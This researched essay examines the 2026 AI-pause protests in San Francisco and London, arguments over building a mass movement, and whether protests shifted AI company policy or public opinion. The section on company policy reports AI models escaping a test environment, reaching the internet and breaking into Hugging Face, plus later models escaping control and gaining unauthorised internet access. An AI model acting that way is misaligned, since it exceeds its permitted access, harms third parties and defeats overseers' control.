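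Elmore accepted much of this. She said she knew the subject too well to see how a newcomer would read the flyer, and that her proofreaders hadn't warned her. But Samin had warned her in late January that the wording could suggest OpenAI was helping with "offensives". He later said he had come to believe the organisers knew the message was misleading. His warning weakens Elmore's explanation, but people often read a criticism, disagree with it and carry on. The public evidence that the message was misleading is much stronger than the evidence that it was deceptive.

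By March 2026 OpenAI had a Pentagon contract, which drew its own protest. Elmore's suspicion about where OpenAI's relationship with the Pentagon was heading therefore looks more accurate now than her description of that relationship did at the time.

Some advocates find it hard to reconcile protest signs with their standards of accuracy. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, went to the September 2023 protest at Meta. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, he wondered how anyone becomes confident enough in a claim "to bring it the energy that activism seems to require". His own sign said "Careful Now", which was not misleading but probably wouldn't work as a chant.

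### Whether a broad movement would lose the point

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), published six months before the first big San Francisco march, made the fullest case against seeking mass support. Leicht argued that a movement needs a simple, stable goal, which AI safety lacks because the useful policies keep changing with the technology. A campaign organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have been asking for something unworkable by 2025. AI safety campaigners also couldn't tell whether they were succeeding, because they can't observe the risk of extinction falling, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits.

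Leicht expected such a movement to drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of big technology companies. He also thought it would make politicians doubt that public support for AI safety was genuine. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thought this happened because the opposition looked like a real grassroots revolt. If safety funders had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. He thought the movement would damage experts' credibility too, because opponents would blame them for whatever its wildest members did. He preferred narrow groups with their own causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

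The demand for a conditional pause partly meets this objection, because it doesn't name a model or an amount of computing power that would go out of date. Stop the AI Race asked for the same thing in July 2026 as in March. Leicht could fairly reply that a demand can stay the same for years without ever being useful.

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Leicht's view was typical of the AI safety community's "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape what it does. AI safety can't match the industry's money, so it needs allies with power of their own. In 2025 polling by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, which supports his case for allies. The podcaster John Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, said that campaigners would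 have to "take side roads to get to the destination", through worries about children and data centres, and that those who refused were stuck.

Sherman's support is awkward for this side because his remark about burning down the labs is the sort of embarrassment that Leicht predicted. But McCoy's case has also gained support, as the unions and activists behind Irreplaceable didn't wait for AI safety funders to decide whether a mass movement was wise. Leicht had conceded to Transformer that there is a huge gap in understanding between people who think they are insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution to it.

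In practice, AI safety advocates find it difficult to protest alongside people who are there for other reasons. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, wrote in February 2026 that the vast majority of people in AI safety favour broad coalition protests in theory but have misgivings once they meet the other groups. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" with a bad understanding of the problem, and gave data centres' water use as an example. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a marcher's account of the London protest that Miller was organising, fits his description. The marcher believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, called the worry about water "dumb", took deepfakes and job losses seriously, and came away with mixed feelings.

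Miller's solution was to keep the two main groups' names, sign-up pages and demands separate. In San Francisco, Mehta told readers to expect marchers who cared about water or never used AI, and saw this as a chance to talk to people who would never read LessWrong. So far it seems to have worked, since a mixed crowd marched in July behind a demand that AI safety people had written. But one march is a weak test of Leicht's fear, which was about what happens to a movement over several years, once the newcomers want a say in its demands.

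### Support for the marches of 2026

Several prominent rationalists supported the 2026 marches, with reservations. Scott Alexander announced the one in March on his widely read blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Open Thread 424*, and called a mutual pause "a reasonable ask". He thought companies were so unlikely to agree to it that the protest would probably do more to raise awareness than to bring about a pause. He also explained that the marchers were leaving out Google DeepMind because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already informally agreed to something similar in principle.

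Nate Soares spoke at the march in March, and Trazzi expected him to return in July. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which helped create the field of AI safety and, as Transformer noted, had for decades treated persuading the general public as a distraction. His participation reflects a change of strategy, but it is little evidence of what the middle of the community thinks, because Soares is more pessimistic than most. He co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Krueger described the March crowd as the sort of people drawn to that book. They already agreed with PauseAI about the danger and had now started attending protests. Krueger wondered how to get millions of worried Americans to join them.

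*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes how someone who went to PauseAI's conference found the group's strategy more reasonable than expected and moved towards supporting it. But people who go to a PauseAI conference are presumably already partly persuaded.

There is better evidence that the community as a whole has become more supportive of political work. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, people responded to a 2022 proposal to shift effort from research to outreach by saying that outreach would backfire. In a February 2026 survey, AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. Those priorities include much besides protest, and the head of CeSIA mainly wants more meetings with the hundred to a thousand people who decide AI policy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *The current bottleneck* received 67 points, while Mehta's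 invitation to the July march received 17. Forum votes are a crude measure, but they are consistent with a community that now wants more political pressure and mostly prefers to apply it through meetings.

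## Evidence of effects on company policy and public opinion

The protesters' demands were specific enough to check, and the companies don't appear to have met any of them in full. By late 2026, however, the companies' chief executives were making remarks similar to the protesters' messages. The San Francisco marches may not have prompted these remarks, because some of those that organisers cite came before the marches, and the executives gave other reasons for the later ones.

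### The Pentagon contract

In February 2024 PauseAI US and No AGI asked OpenAI to stop working towards AGI and to drop the Pentagon as a client. OpenAI did neither, and two years later it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, which goes much further than its 2024 work on cybersecurity tools. Local News Matters (2026) quoted a company statement that the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models".

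Public pressure may have affected the terms of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic had just refused to let the Pentagon use its models more widely, because it feared mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI's willingness to step in set off the QuitGPT boycott. Within days OpenAI announced extra safeguards in the contract. QuitGPT's rally can't have been the cause, because it took place the day after the announcement. The boycott is a more likely cause, since OpenAI could lose customers.

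### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

Stop The AI Race wrote on its event page for the summer march that two chief executives had already moved toward supporting a conditional pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to one, and Amodei had said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race.

In the World Economic Forum's published transcript of the session they shared, Hassabis said that "it would be good to have a bit of a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get things right. He added, "But that would require some coordination." He was supporting a coordinated slowdown, which is weaker than promising to stop.

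Amodei expected AI to outdo humans at everything within a year or two, but said he would prefer Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years. When the interviewer pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between "me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

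The organisers' account is roughly fair, but it leaves out the chips. Amodei gave a reason to doubt that a pause would happen, but he didn't explain why he couldn't make the promise the marchers wanted. A company that has promised to stop when everyone else does can carry on if rivals in China never stop.

Both men spoke two months before the first big San Francisco march, so the marches can't have influenced them. A protest at DeepMind in London in September 2025 could have, since the organisers say a conditional pause was its main demand. However, the order of events is the only evidence for this, and Hassabis told the Davos audience that he had been thinking about the risks since DeepMind began.

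### Anthropic's own promise to pause

A month after Davos, Anthropic weakened the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explained that under the first version, the company had to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

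Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justified dropping the commitment by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Stop the AI Race told marchers that Anthropic had "quietly dropped" its commitment, but the company had announced the new policy and published its reasoning. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

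Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every frontier competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. These promises are about safety standards, so a rival that stopped work would not trigger them. But they rest on the same reasoning as the marchers' demand, that a company can do more if it knows others will too.

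Anthropic adopted this reasoning before the marchers first arrived in March. If earlier protests, such as Reichstadter's thirty-day hunger strike, influenced the company, they did not persuade it to keep the stronger promise.

Anthropic came closest to what the marchers wanted in early June, when it argued for a pause, but only if several leading developers in different countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). Protesters had made nearly the same demand outside its office eleven weeks earlier. If the protests influenced company policy at all, this is the most plausible example. But Anthropic's stated concern was that AI was getting closer to building its own successors, and it recommended an agreement, whereas the marchers wanted a personal commitment from Amodei. Trazzi has insisted on that difference.

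### Whether chief executives were listening

In July 2026 Trazzi said that chief executives were listening. He based this on their public blog posts and on private exchanges with one of them. Outsiders can't check the private exchanges, and an executive may reply to a campaigner only out of politeness.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei called for a law that would require outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and would let the government block unsafe ones. He compared this to the way regulators approve aircraft. His main evidence that the law was now needed was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage AI could do to computer security. He wrote that more drastic measures might become necessary, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

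Amodei discussed the public's hostility to data centres and attributed it largely to wider economic anxieties about AI. This shows he was paying attention to opponents of AI, but it is poor evidence that he was listening to people who had marched for a pause.

Later events make Trazzi's claim look more plausible. In late July, less than three weeks after the second march, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as Trazzi had been telling reporters since March.

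Protesters had been trying to reach these people on the sidewalk for two years. They wanted the means to slow down later, but didn't ask their employers to promise anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further and hoped that companies would start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government got involved.

A security incident at OpenAI is also a more obvious cause than the march. That month the company had revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (Euronews, 2026) presented the staff petition as a reaction to that incident. At about the same time, Altman said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, although in 2023 he had dismissed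 the open letter calling for a pause as short on technical detail. Syzov's report for a Ukrainian technology site, *Сем Альтман прагне уповільнити темпи розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), attributed his change of mind partly to the break-in, which Altman called the first security incident he had felt very keenly.

In September the executives went further, but again events other than the protests may explain why. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became public on 8 September. Three days later Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, and Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) mentioned recent incidents in which models had escaped human control. On 12 September Amodei called for an immediate slowdown, warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole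 internet. Altman agreed the same day. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) thought that Coxon's resignation had brought the safety debate to the public's attention, though Amodei's essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to it. Some critics suspected a commercial motive, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

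One reason Altman gave is consistent with public pressure having influenced him. He said a greater focus on safety would have downsides but was worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Protesters may have contributed to his concern about that confidence, but so may a widely publicised resignation and a model's hacking of another company, both of which reached far more people.

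The Stop the AI Race rally of 17 September was partly a response to these statements. Trazzi complained that the federal government hadn't answered the executives' calls, so he wanted San Francisco to act. The city doesn't appear to have declared the "AI Emergency" he asked for.

Three days after that rally, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It ended the pause on 1 October. In November, the company said it had paused because a research model had gained limited internet access. The timing alone does not show that the protest influenced the decision.

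A similar coincidence followed the Ban RSI protest outside Anthropic on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He said that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and would now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The waiting period concerns the practice the protesters feared, but they wanted a ban. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei said the six-week delay was mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei had also told the Davos audience in January that "AI systems building AI systems" was the biggest thing to watch, so he was already aware of the issue before the protest.

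### What the polls can tell us

Many Americans were wary of AI by 2026. In April, Angelo cited a recent NBC News poll that found 26% of US voters viewed the technology positively and 46% negatively. He did not give the sample size or the wording of the question. He attributed the growing hostility to warnings about jobs, the prospect of higher electricity bills and the dangers to children.

A single poll can't show that opinion changed, let alone why. Even if it had changed, one percentage point of American voters is more than a million people, and only around 150 people marched in March, covered mostly by local television and technology sites. Crediting the rallies with a national trend would require some evidence that opinion changed more among people who had heard of them than among people who hadn't. The issues that worry most people also have little to do with the protesters' main argument,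 since extinction ranked last among the public's concerns in Seismic's 2025 polling.

Organisers have treated the polls as a sign that the public already agrees with them. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer in November 2025 that a pause on AGI was "broadly popular with the US public". The article included no figures for this, but cited an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Trazzi also cited polls in favour of regulation. People can want AI companies to follow safety rules without wanting them to stop, so these polls are weak evidence of support for a pause. If De Simone is right that people already support one, that is also a reason to doubt that the rallies persuaded them.

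### Research on how people react to protests

No study appears to have measured the effect of the San Francisco protests on anyone's opinion. Researchers could run a simple one by showing half of a random sample a news report about the July march and the other half an unrelated story, then asking everyone the same questions about a pause. This would also test Ruthenis's fear that small protests put people off.

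The closest evidence comes from Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, and concerns a different cause. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and Insulate Britain itself declared that its campaign had failed. But Social Change Lab credited the protests with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, and more moderate groups then made progress that led to changes in policy. Transformer's summary of the research doesn't give the size of the effect or explain how the researchers separated it from other factors.

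This is an example of a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's most confrontational members help its moderate ones. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the effect can also be negative, particularly when people turn to violence and the whole movement "feels tarnished". The research is therefore more relevant to Stop AI, which blocks doors, than to PauseAI, which would be one of the moderate groups that might benefit. The findings may not apply to AI at all. A government can pay for insulation without anyone else's agreement, whereas a pause requires rival companies, and probably rival countries, to stop together. The attack on Altman's home also gave the public something much worse than a blocked road to associate with the movement.

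Social Change Lab has also studied opinion about AI, and found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. This lends some support to Elmore's decision to mention the Pentagon in her 2024 announcement, though not to how she described OpenAI's work. However, the finding doesn't show that a protest about autonomous weapons would change people's minds.

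### Smaller effects

The protests got news coverage and connected campaigners with each other. PauseAI lists six news items about the February 2024 rally alone, and Trazzi had brought together 13 groups by July 2026. He is probably the most important traceable recruit, since his frustration with a small PauseAI protest led him to organise bigger ones.

London offers a better example than San Francisco of a small protest leading to a larger one. A PauseAI protest there in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, and a march in February 2026 drew about 300 at its peak. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK saw a direct connection: "What seemed like a tiny protest eight months ago was leading to this". He may be partly right, but PauseAI organised the march with a new group, Pull the Plug, which could have brought its own supporters. Its founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction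 Rebellion. In San Francisco, attendance grew from March to July but fell in September.

Unions have become involved mainly through Irreplaceable, a campaign that launched a month after the second march. KQED reported that the campaign wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and press for federal laws. The marches may have helped Max Blair of Stop the AI Race get a speaking slot at the campaign's October rally, but there is no evidence that they persuaded the unions to join.
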